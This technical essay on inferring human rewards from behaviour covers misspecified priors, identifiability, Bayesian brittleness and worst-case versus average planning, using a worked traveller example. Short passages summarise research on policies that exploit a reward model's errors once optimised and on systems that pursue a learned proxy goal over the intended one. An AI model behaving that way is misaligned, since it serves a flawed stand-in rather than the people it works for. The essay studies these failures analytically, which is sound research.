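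A more serious limitation is that the proof shows that for every ε there is some safe amount of error, but not how much. A direct calculation could give a number, but in general it would depend on the probability of the model's least likely action. With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount of 0.95 and β = 1, the values of two actions can differ by up to 40, and the worse action can have a probability of about 4 in 10¹⁸. A tolerance that covers such cases would be too small to be useful.

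A small example shows how much of a prior such a set can contain. Suppose an environment has two states and two actions, and the reward for each transition independently follows a standard normal distribution. The part of the reward that affects the ranking of policies has 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 dimensions. The stakes are the length of a random vector in two dimensions, so they exceed x with probability exp(−x²/2). They are below 0.1 about 0.5 per cent of the time and above 3.25 about as often, so limiting them to this range gives a δ of about 1 per cent. To cover errors in the discount and the transition function as well, we can replace the upper limit on the stakes with a limit of 4.7 on the norm of the whole reward, which leaves δ at about 1 per cent.

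The tolerance for error is also easy to calculate in the simplest version of this environment, where both actions in a state lead to the same next state with certainty. With β = 1 and stakes between 0.1 and 3.25, any two rewards more than 0.1 apart have policies at least about 0.01 apart, which corresponds to a difference of 0.7 percentage points in the probability of an action in one state. For small m, the tolerance is about ε × m, and the probability of falling below the minimum is about m²/2. Making the minimum ten times smaller therefore makes the tolerance ten times smaller and this part of δ a hundred times smaller. In the earlier problem with one state and two actions, the same change made δ only ten times smaller.

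Under the same kind of prior, near-trivial rewards quickly become rarer as the environment grows. With ten states and three actions, the relevant part of the reward has 20 dimensions, and the stakes fall below 1 only about twice in 10 billion draws. Excluding near-trivial rewards then rules out almost no one's reward, provided that people's rewards vary independently across all these transitions.

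## What happens when the prior is wrong

The last of these figures assumes that people's rewards vary independently across transitions. Suppose instead that people in the ten-state environment care about only two things, so that two independent factors determine all 20 relevant dimensions of their rewards. If the average squared stakes stay the same, the stakes are below 1 for about 5 per cent of people instead of two in 10 billion. A designer who assumed independence would underestimate this risk by a factor of more than 100 million.

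An error of this kind leaves most of the proof intact, because the prior enters it only through δ.

### How much of the guarantee survives

Let κ be the total variation distance between the assumed distribution of rewards and the real one. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event. One such event is that the true reward lies outside the plausible set. The assumed probability of this event is δ, so its real probability is at most δ + κ, and the guarantee falls from 1 − δ to

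1 − δ − κ.

Another bound applies when no event is more than C times as likely under the real distribution as under the assumed one. The true reward then lies outside the set with probability at most Cδ, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − Cδ.

A larger plausible set improves the second bound but hardly improves the first. If C is 5, reducing δ from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the guarantee from 95 to 99.5 per cent. If all we know is that κ is 0.05, no reduction in δ can raise the guarantee above 95 per cent. We might have to rely on the first bound if 5 per cent of people belonged to a group the designer had never considered, because the prior might give that group's rewards no probability, and C could then be infinite.

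In the earlier problem with one state and two actions, the designer assumed that Δ, the difference in reward between the actions, follows a standard normal distribution. Suppose real preferences are ten times weaker, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then κ is about 0.80 and C is 10.

| Smallest size of Δ in the set | Promised success | Bound using κ | Bound using C | Real share of people in the set |
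|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 4.3% | None | 4.6% |
| 0.02 | 98.4% | 18.6% | 84.0% | 84.1% |

With a minimum of 0.2, the guaranteed 84 per cent falls to about 5 per cent. Lowering the minimum to 0.02 restores the 84 per cent, but the model then tolerates only a tenth as much error in behaviour.

The learner may still do better than the guarantee. In the earlier example, where everyone takes action 1 four percentage points more often than the model predicts, the learner fails for only 6.4 per cent of the assumed population but about 45 per cent of the real one, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

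Not every error in the prior is harmful. If real preferences were ten times stronger than assumed, only 1.6 per cent of people would fall below the minimum of 0.2. But a plausible set that also limits the size of rewards, as the traveller's did, would then exclude people whose preferences are too strong, so a designer cannot always be safe by underestimating the strength of preferences.

### What more data can repair

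A learner that updates its prior on the behaviour it observes might hope to correct these errors. By Bayes' rule, its odds between two rewards after seeing the data are

P(R1 | data) / P(R2 | data) = [P(data | R1) / P(data | R2)] × [P(R1) / P(R2)].

If the two rewards predict different behaviour and the model is right, the likelihood ratio grows or shrinks exponentially with the amount of data and eventually outweighs any reasonable prior. Suppose Δ is 0.5 and two learners watch the same person, one with the standard normal prior and the other with the narrow prior. After 100 choices in typical proportions, the first learner estimates Δ at about 0.48 and the second at about 0.10. After 10,000 choices, their estimates are 0.50 and 0.48.

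If two rewards predict the same behaviour, the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the odds between them never change. At a discount of 0.90, the traveller's rewards (4.8, 2, 4) and (4.8, 38, −36) both make the detour better by 0.8. A learner that starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the first will have the same odds after a million trips. At a discount of 0.95, the two rewards favour opposite routes, so if a machine later uses the inferred reward at that discount, its choice of route depends only on the prior. If the two rewards are equally common among such travellers, a learner that always returns the first is wrong for half of them.

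*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for causal-entropy agents, these blind spots consist of potential shaping and changes to parts of the environment the agent never reaches. Economists have long known the general problem, which Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, called the absence of a "Bayesian free lunch". If the data cannot identify all of a model's parameters, some quantity has exactly the same distribution after the data as before.

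Observing behaviour can still indirectly change the probability the learner assigns to a shaped reward. In an earlier example, 1 per cent of all travellers had the strange reward, but among travellers who took the detour 69 per cent of the time, 10 per cent had it. A learner with the right discount that observes this rate should therefore raise the probability of the strange reward from 1 to 10 per cent. Both probabilities come from the prior, and observing more trips after that does not change the result.

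*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that in some models a prior can settle a question that the data leave open. For example, if we know the value of the direct route and assume that the second leg is always worth twice the first, the traveller's behaviour determines the value of both legs. If the assumption is false, more data will make the learner certain of the wrong values.

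Many algorithms favour some rewards over others without calling this a prior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a normalisation rule to pick one reward from each set of rewards that differ only by shaping. The paper notes that if the behavioural model is wrong, the chosen reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's real reward.

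A sensitivity analysis can show how much depends on this part of the prior. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* calls this part the "unrevisable component" and proposes varying only it. For the traveller, that would mean fixing how common each rate of taking the detour is and varying the odds between the rewards that explain each rate. If the preferred route at 0.95 changes as the odds change, then the traveller's behaviour is not enough to determine which route to prefer.

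Observing more people can correct the prior's predictions about behaviour. If the standard normal prior were right, about 16 per cent of people would take action 1 between 45 and 55 per cent of the time. Under the narrow distribution, about 95 per cent would, so a few dozen people with long records would be enough to reveal the error. The records would not show whether people have weak preferences or choose carelessly, because the standard normal prior with a β of 0.1 predicts exactly the same frequencies as the narrow distribution.

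All this assumes that the behavioural model is right. When it is wrong, data can outweigh a good prior as well as a bad one. If a traveller with the reward (4.8, 38, −36) has a discount of 0.90 and the learner assumes 0.95, the learner comes to rule out the true reward, as described earlier. With β = 1, each trip adds an average of 0.38 to the log odds in favour of (4.8, 2, 4). After 100 trips, these odds have typically grown by a factor of about 10¹⁶, enough to overturn almost any prior that favoured the true reward.

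Steinhardt and Evans give a more lifelike example in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One learner assumes that she acts optimally apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it is very confident that she does not care about the task. When she finally does the work, its estimate returns roughly to where it began, because it attributes the whole sequence to noise. A second learner also allows for hyperbolic discounting, and it never becomes confident that she does not care.

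The value that a wrong model settles on is called the pseudo-true value. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) found that, for one class of estimation problems, small changes in the prior can prevent convergence to this value.

### Brittleness and stability

Two groups of results in Bayesian statistics seem to disagree about how much small errors in the prior or the model matter. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) contains the pessimistic results, but it begins with an example in which small errors are harmless. A bag holds 102 coins, of which one always lands heads and the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin and gets ten heads in a row, so the probability that it is the coin that always lands heads is about 0.91. If we had assumed that the bag held 100 coins and that the rest were fair, when in fact it held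 102 and the rest landed heads 49 per cent of the time, our answer would still be 0.91, and the correct one would be 0.93.

With continuous quantities, by contrast, a tiny change in the assumptions can greatly change the estimate. Suppose we want the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 and have one observation, very close to 0.5. Owhadi and colleagues describe a family of distributions whose means cover the whole range, and from which we would estimate a mean of 0.5. They then cut the probability density by a factor of a billion in a tiny interval around 0.5 for every member of the family except those with a mean close to 1. The two families are nearly identical, but under the second one the observation is almost impossible unless the mean is close to 1, so the estimate moves close to 1. A similar change would give an estimate close to 0.

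Their theorem generalises this example. If the measurements are fine enough, models arbitrarily close to the original can lead to any conclusion the prior allowed, regardless of the number of observations. Hong and colleagues designed their misleading demonstrator in a similar way, but gave it a spike in probability at the observed actions instead of a gap.

Anyone who describes typical human rewards must specify a prior by listing only some of its features. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) shows that priors can agree on how any finite number of a distribution's moments vary, such as its mean and its average square, and still give estimates of the mean anywhere from 0 to 1.

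Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proved a more reassuring bound. If two priors differ by κ in total variation and the learner applies the same model to the same data, its final beliefs differ by at most

(2 / Z) · κ.

Here Z is the average likelihood of the data under the first prior, with the likelihood scaled to be at most 1. Z shrinks as the data become more informative, so the bound weakens. In the two-action problem with the standard normal prior, Z is about 0.20 after 100 evenly split choices, and a κ of 0.01 can change the final beliefs by at most about 0.10. After 10,000 such choices, Z is about 0.02 and the bound for the same κ reaches 1, so it no longer limits how much the beliefs can change.

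In the earlier example, data outweighed the prior. Sprungk explains that this can happen only if the prior gives some probability to values near the truth, and a small change to the prior can remove that probability. Suppose Δ is 0.5 and we delete the interval from 0.49 to 0.51 from the standard normal prior. This removes only 0.7 per cent of the probability, but with enough data the learner becomes certain that Δ is at one edge of the gap. Its beliefs then barely overlap with the correct ones, so their total variation distance is close to 1. But the estimate is wrong by only 0.01, and the learner still identifies the preferred action. A gap does serious harm when the nearest remaining reward is far from the true one, as when a plausible set excludes a whole kind of reward.

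The two groups of results also measure errors in the model differently. Owhadi and colleagues treat two models as close if they give similar probabilities to the possible data overall, so a difference confined to a small part of that data hardly counts. Sprungk compares the likelihoods the models give to the observed data, so a gap there counts as a large difference. A designer of a behavioural model usually has evidence only that it is close in the first sense, since nobody knows in advance which actions a person will take.

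*A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) gives a stability bound that holds across a restricted class of priors, whereas Sprungk's results are local. Such results compare the conclusions drawn from two priors, and both may be wrong if they rely on the same bad behavioural model.

Owhadi and colleagues accept that inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, so the extreme form of brittleness should not arise in the finite environments considered here. It is a greater concern for continuous actions such as steering. Errors can also build up over a long record. In another of their examples, the aim is to estimate how often a number exceeds 0.75, and the prior fixes only the number's expected mean, at 0.375. Before any data are observed, the estimate can be at most 0.5. If the probability of each observation may vary by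 a factor of 1.1 either way, this maximum rises to 0.87 after ten observations and above 0.999 after fifty.

Giving a little prior probability to rewards outside the plausible set may help when the prior is wrong, but it may do harm if the behavioural model is wrong. Owhadi and colleagues point out that a tiny amount of added probability near the true reward can be enough for the learner to converge on it. But if any reward is allowed, a causal-entropy model can explain any policy that gives every action some probability. With enough data, a learner that has not ruled out extreme rewards will favour an extreme reward that fits the model's errors over an ordinary reward that fits slightly less well.

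### Why simplicity is not enough

The most general proposal for a prior is Occam's razor, which favours simple explanations. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that it fails when the learner has to infer a person's irrationality along with their reward. In the paper's setup, the learner knows the person's policy exactly and looks for a planner and a reward that together produce it. A planner is a behavioural model, meaning a function from rewards to policies.

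For any reward whatever, some planner turns it into the observed policy. Someone who always takes the detour may prefer it and choose well, or prefer the direct route and always choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann identify three degenerate pairs that fit every policy:

- a planner that follows the observed policy whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
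- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

The complexity of a pair is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest one for the policy alone. Adding a few instructions to that program produces any of the three degenerate pairs, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

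The true pair is probably more complex than the degenerate pairs, because it has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is, including how much more an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that much of this information is not in the policy, because people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about which choices are rational. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples. If it is right, a simplicity prior that halves the probability for each extra bit will strongly favour the degenerate pairs.

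The true pair also has a mirror image, in which the planner and the reward both change sign. This pair fits the behavior equally well, and its description is only a few bits longer or shorter. Even a ten-bit difference would give odds of about 1,000 to 1, so the prior may favor one pair over the other, but those odds would reflect the programming language, not the person. The complexity of the degenerate pairs also depends on the language, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable one, in which operations such as changing a sign are short.

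None of this applies directly when the behavioural model is fixed, as it is in the high-probability guarantee. With Boltzmann rationality and a β of 1, a traveller who takes the detour 69 per cent of the time must value it 0.8 more than the direct route. The problem returns if the learner also infers β and allows negative values, because a β of −1 and a preference of 0.8 for the direct route fit the same behaviour equally well. Requiring β to be positive rules out this second explanation, but people's behaviour cannot confirm that assumption.

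Fixing the model only partly rules out the second degenerate pair. A reward of 1 for whatever the person does makes their policy optimal, so a learner that assumes optimality and prefers simple rewards may choose that reward. The causal-entropy model has a similar reward, proportional to the logarithm of each action's probability. If the model is right, this reward ranks policies correctly in the original environment, but it may not in other environments.

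### Where a prior could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about likely rewards and about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake, so they must share some of these assumptions. The authors hope that a few will be enough.

A prior that looks neutral does not avoid this problem. Suppose we know nothing about the traveller and draw each of the three rewards uniformly from 0 to 1. At a discount of 0.90, this prior gives an 81 per cent chance that the traveller prefers the detour, because two legs offer more reward than one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) constructs priors for particular environments and proves that they can be biased in a new environment that differs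 only in its discount.

Convenience is also a poor basis for choosing a prior. *Priors Matter* (2025) studies Bayesian deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of actions. It finds that the usual normal priors on the network's parameters are misspecified and that better priors improve performance. The paper explains that knowledge about the world is almost impossible to translate into a distribution over network parameters. It does not concern reward inference, but this explanation would also apply to a reward represented by a neural network.

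A more promising source is behaviour in tasks where the reward is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using such tasks to learn directly how behaviour maps to reward, as a practical answer to Armstrong and Mindermann. The choice of tasks acts as a prior. If shaped rewards are rare among the training tasks, the learner will treat them as rare everywhere. People may also behave differently when pursuing a goal set by an experimenter than when pursuing their own.

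Watching the same person in several environments can distinguish rewards that watching them in one environment cannot. Suppose the traveller may now end the journey at s1. With the reward (4.8, 2, 4) and β = 1, a traveller who reached s1 would stop there only about 2 per cent of the time, since going on is worth 4. With (4.8, 38, −36), they would almost always go to s1 and stop there. A single trip could therefore distinguish these rewards, even though a million trips in the original environment could not. But this requires a model that holds in both environments. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the planner is also unknown, more environments need not help, because the degenerate pairs can explain behaviour in all of them.

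If the learner's β is wrong, the plausible set must still contain a rescaled reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which also uses several environments, therefore requires the rescaled reward to stay within the assumed limit on reward size.

We could also ask people what they want. The traveller could say whether they enjoy the first leg for its own sake, which would make a reward of 38 either credible or absurd. But answering is also behaviour, so it needs its own model. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their values depend on the order of the questions. Answers are most useful when their errors differ from those in the behavioural data, because we can then use one source to find mistakes in the other. Experts can also rule out rewards, for example by establishing that a patient cannot care about a measurement they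 never see.

It is difficult to check whether the true reward is in the resulting set. If no plausible reward fits the behaviour, then the model or the set is wrong. But a good fit is only weak evidence that they are right, because a learner that assumes the wrong discount can find an ordinary reward that perfectly fits the behaviour of a traveller whose true reward is strange.

To check δ directly, we would need a random sample of people whose rewards we had established in some other way. Even if all those rewards were in the set, we would need 299 people to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that δ is at most 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to conclude that it is at most 0.1 per cent. The result would apply only to the population we sampled.

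## Whether closeness with high probability is enough once the reward is optimised

Even an accurate δ only limits how often the learned reward is far from the true one. When a machine maximises the learned reward, the loss also depends on how bad each mistake is.

### From a small distance to a small loss

By the regret bound for STARC distances, a machine that maximises a reward within ε of the true one loses at most Uε of the true reward's range, from the worst policy to the best. If the learned reward is further away, the machine can lose the whole range. As a share of the range, the expected loss is therefore at most

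(1 − δ)Uε + δ ≤ Uε + δ.

If Uε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, the limit is 0.06.

The size of U depends on the environment. A policy's return depends only on how often it makes each transition, with later transitions discounted. One valid choice of U is twice the largest distance between the transition frequencies of any two policies, divided by the smallest width of the set of all such frequencies. For a single choice among three options, this gives about 2.3. Suppose the options are really worth 100, 79 and 0, but the learned reward makes the first two almost equal and slightly favours the second. The distance between the true and learned rewards is 0.1, and a machine that optimises the learned reward chooses the second option, losing 21 per cent of the range between the best and worst options.

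U is much larger when some states are rare. Suppose a machine chooses between two actions, with 99 per cent of its choices on ordinary days and 1 per cent in emergencies. The right action is worth 1 more on an ordinary day and 50 more in an emergency. If the learned reward is correct about emergencies but gives the wrong action 0.1 more on ordinary days, it is only 0.011 from the true reward. A machine that optimises it chooses the wrong action on every ordinary day and loses two-thirds of the range. U is about 198 here, so limiting the loss to 10 per cent would require an ε of about 0.0005.

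A different STARC distance avoids this problem. Skalse and colleagues proved that the range of a reward is a valid norm. If we use this norm both to standardise rewards and to measure the difference between them, U is at most 2 in every environment. The two rewards in the emergency example are then 0.66 apart instead of 0.011. But computing a range requires finding the best and the worst policy.

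Accuracy on test data is not a substitute for a small STARC distance, because optimisation changes which situations arise. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the resulting error using the reward model's error on its training distribution and a coefficient that measures how far the policy moves from that distribution. Suppose an action makes up one in 10,000 training cases and the model overvalues it by 10. The average error in training is 0.001, but if the optimised policy always takes that action, the average error becomes 10. A small STARC distance rules this out because it limits the loss for every policy.

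### What the expected loss leaves out

If each loss is measured as a share of the person's own range, no loss can count for more than 1. Suppose 99 per cent of people have a range of 1 and lose 0.05 each, while the 1 per cent outside the plausible set have a range of 1,000 and lose the full 1,000. The average share lost is about 0.06, but the average loss is about 10, nearly all of it borne by the 1 per cent.

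A plausible set that limits the size of rewards excludes such people by design. In the earlier two-state, two-action environment, restricting the stakes to between 0.1 and 3.25 excluded about 0.5 per cent of people at each end. With normally distributed rewards, the nearly indifferent people at the bottom have 0.03 per cent of everyone's combined stakes, and those at the top have 1.4 per cent. But if the chance of having stakes above x fell in proportion to x^(−1.5), the top 0.5 per cent of people would have 17 per cent of the total. Adding up stakes assumes that everyone's rewards are on a common scale.

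Optimisation also makes individual failures worse. Suppose a machine with a discount of 0.95 now travels for the earlier travellers, who discount at 0.90 and take the detour 69 per cent of the time. For a traveller with the reward (4.8, 2, 4), copying this behaviour loses 0.31 per trip on average, and always taking the detour loses nothing. For a traveller with the reward (4.8, 38, −36), copying loses 0.69 and always taking the detour loses 1. If 99 per cent of the travellers have the first reward and the rest have the second, a machine that optimises the first reward will always take the detour. This is much better than copying on average, but worse for the travellers with the second reward.

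The high-probability guarantee has the same form as value at risk, the finance term for a limit that losses stay within with a given probability. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that value at risk ignores how large the losses beyond that limit are, which is a problem when rare outcomes are catastrophic. The guarantee has the same weakness, because it does not depend on whether the loss from a failure is 1 or 1,000.

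### Planning for the worst case

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* divides existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods choose any reward that fits the behaviour and maximise it, as the high-probability argument allows. The other two groups instead take account of all the plausible rewards that fit. Worst-case methods choose the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest, and average methods minimise the expected loss under some weighting of the rewards.

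Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, take the worst-case approach. They also give an algorithm for judging which of two policies is better, with guarantees on data and computation. In their later paper on centroids, they warn that worst-case planning can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute.

Minimising worst-case loss can also fail to favour any policy. The centroid paper describes an expert who always takes the first of three actions. Some rewards of size k make all three actions equally good where the expert acts, so the expert's choice puts no limit on k. In a new environment the actions have different effects, and every policy has a loss proportional to k under some compatible reward. Since k has no limit, the worst-case loss is infinite for every policy, so all policies tie. The paper proves this only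 for one constructed example.

The same thing happens in the traveller example. Suppose the learner knows that the traveller discounts at 0.90 with β = 1, and sees them take the detour 69 per cent of the time. Apart from changes that never matter, the compatible rewards are (4.8, 2 + 0.9x, 4 − x) for any number x. At a discount of 0.95, the detour is better by 1 − 0.05x, which can be any number. The next table shows the effect of limiting the size of the reward for the second leg.

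| Limit on second leg | Detour's advantage at 0.95 | How often the worst-case policy takes the detour | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 to 1.3 | 100% | 0 |
| 40 | −1.2 to 2.8 | 70% | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | −49.2 to 50.8 | 51% | 25.0 |
| None | Unlimited | Any frequency | Infinite |

With a limit of 10, the machine always takes the detour, and with a limit of 1,000, it does so about half the time. Its choice therefore depends on the limit, which cannot be inferred from the traveller's behaviour.

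Worst-case planning does better when caution sacrifices little reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, consider a designer who writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and forgets that it might meet lava. Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants in the training environment. Since that environment contains no lava, rewards that penalise lava fit the evidence as well as rewards that do not. The robot samples rewards from its posterior distribution and plans for the worst of them. In simulated maps with 5 per cent lava, it entered the lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally.

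Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this robot would also avoid a pot of gold if it had never seen one. They also found that the robot's choice depends on where the zero point of the rewards is set. Suppose action 1 is better than action 2 by 10 under most sampled rewards and worse by 1 under the rest. If action 2's reward is set to 0 in every sample, the worst case for action 1 is −1, so the robot chooses action 2. If action 1's reward is set to 0 instead, the worst case for action 2 is −10, so the robot chooses action 1. The zero point does not matter if the robot minimises its largest loss relative to the best policy, as in the table.

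### Planning for the average

Planning for the average is simpler, because the policy that minimises the expected loss is the one that maximises return under the mean reward. The expected loss is the average of the best possible returns minus the policy's average return. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second equals the policy's return under the mean reward because returns are linear in the reward. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, the choice of policy therefore doesn't account for how uncertain the reward is.

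Suppose the limit is 1,000 and all values for the second leg are equally likely. Their mean is 0, so the mean reward is (4.8, 5.6, 0), and the machine always takes the detour. It loses 12.1 on average and 49.2 in the worst case. The worst-case policy loses slightly more on average, 12.5, but never more than 25.0, which is about half the other policy's largest loss.

The centroid paper proposes averaging over a bounded set of compatible rewards. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, it proves that the mean reward of an action is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the most likely action in the same state. For the traveller, this gives −0.8 for the direct route and 0 for each leg of the detour, so it also favours the detour. If the expert instead follows one optimal policy, then in the states the expert visits, the mean reward is 1 for each action the expert takes and 0 for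 the others. In simulations where the new environment reversed the direction of every move, the resulting policies mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions.

This average is based on a uniform distribution over all rewards whose optimal values and gaps between actions stay within fixed limits. Positive and negative shaping are then equally likely, so they cancel. The paper describes this distribution as a mathematical tool and does not assume that experts' rewards follow it. But the policy minimises the expected loss only if they do, or if the real distribution has the same mean.

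A similar problem arises when training averages over situations instead of rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies systems that learn a proxy for the intended goal and keep pursuing it when the two conflict. The paper proves that a policy can do this and still have a nearly optimal average score in training. For example, if scores range from 0 to 1 and only one training situation in 1,000 distinguishes the proxy from the goal, failing in all such situations lowers the average by at most 0.001. It also proves that policies that come close to minimising the largest expected regret avoid the problem.

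### Between the average and the worst case

Brown and colleagues compromise by maximising a weighted sum of the average return and the average return over the worst cases, such as the worst 1 per cent of the posterior. The second average is the conditional value at risk, which does depend on how bad those cases are. They argue that the right weights depend on the application. A car should treat an unknown object on the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum can take more risks with an unfamiliar floor pattern. They add that a car designed only to avoid unlikely disasters might never merge onto a busy highway.

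In one experiment, a factory could replace ageing machine parts at a high cost or leave them alone, which was usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. Never replacing anything gave the best average return across 2,000 sampled rewards. The policy optimised for only the worst 1 per cent always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Compromises between these two policies greatly reduced the worst losses while lowering the average return only slightly.

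*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) showed that the same framework can use another measure, entropic risk. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, apply this measure to training from human feedback. If the reward r for a response is uncertain, the policy should treat it as

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

Here β controls caution and is unrelated to the β of Boltzmann rationality. The formula describes an adversary who can make bad rewards more likely, but who incurs a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the original. A large β keeps the adversary near the original distribution, so the result is close to the mean. As β approaches 0, the result approaches the worst case.

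Suppose an action has a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and −9 with probability 0.01.

| Rule | Value of the action |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 |
| Entropic risk, β = 10 | 0.83 |
| Average of the worst 5 per cent | −1 |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | −4.4 |
| Worst case | −9 |

The adversary raises the probability of the bad outcome from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent when β = 10, and to 99.6 per cent when β = 1. If the alternative is to do nothing and get 0, the machine should act only when β is above about 2.6. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, but they note that the two have different roles and need not be equal. A designer must still decide how cautious to be about a 1 per cent chance of losing 9.

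For small sets of reward models, they recommend an approximation, the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is exact if the uncertainty is normally distributed. In the example, it gives 0.41 when β = 1, so the machine would act, although the exact value is −4.4. The approximation underestimates the danger because a rare large loss adds little to the variance. Hahami and colleagues suggest measures such as conditional value at risk when the distribution has heavy tails.

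These rules also guard against a bad outcome only if it appears in the sample. Ten independent draws from the example's distribution would all equal 1 about 90 per cent of the time, and the mean, the entropic formula and the worst case would then all give 1. Similarly, if the plausible set excludes a reward, a machine that plans only over that set gives the reward no weight, however cautious its rule is.

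### Doing as well as the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues offer a second version of their method, which makes worst-case planning less demanding by requiring the machine only to do as well as the demonstrator. In a grid where the demonstrator had visited only white cells, the most cautious form of this version avoided red cells completely. The ordinary version, which does not use the demonstrator as a benchmark, took a shortcut through a red cell because white cells might have carried a penalty too.

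In the traveller example, a machine that copies the demonstrator's 69 per cent does as well as the demonstrator, whatever the true reward is. The worst-case problem therefore has a solution even without a limit on the rewards. But copying is the only solution, because if the machine takes the detour more often or less often than the demonstrator, some compatible reward makes it arbitrarily worse. So the machine can improve on the demonstrator only if it rules out some rewards or accepts some risk.

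*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for a finite class of rewards that the designer specifies in advance. The learner sees prompts and a demonstrator's responses but never learns which reward is correct. It returns several responses to each new prompt. With enough demonstrations, the best of them is on average nearly as good as the demonstrator's single response, for every reward in the class at once.

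Their bound requires about 1,860 demonstrations for a class of 1,000 rewards and about 2,970 for a class of a million, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the permitted gap is 0.05 and the chance of a misleading sample is 1 per cent. A class a thousand times larger therefore needs only about 60 per cent more data, whereas a larger plausible set can make reward inference fail. The method does not infer a reward, so it needs no model of how a reward determines the demonstrator's behaviour.

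The guarantee does not cover rewards outside the class, and it ensures only that the learner performs as well as the demonstrator. It also assumes that someone can pick the best response. Suppose a demonstrator choosing between two answers gives the right one 52 per cent of the time. A learner can always include the right answer by returning both, but if it can return only one, it has to work out which is slightly more common. In such cases, the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted gap.

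Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that a key use of uncertainty about rewards will be to ask the designer further questions. With the limit of 1,000, the direct route is better under some compatible rewards and the detour is better under others, so the machine has a reason to ask the traveller. With the limit of 10, the detour is better under all of them, so the machine has no reason to ask, even if the traveller's true reward is (4.8, 38, −36), which makes the direct route better.
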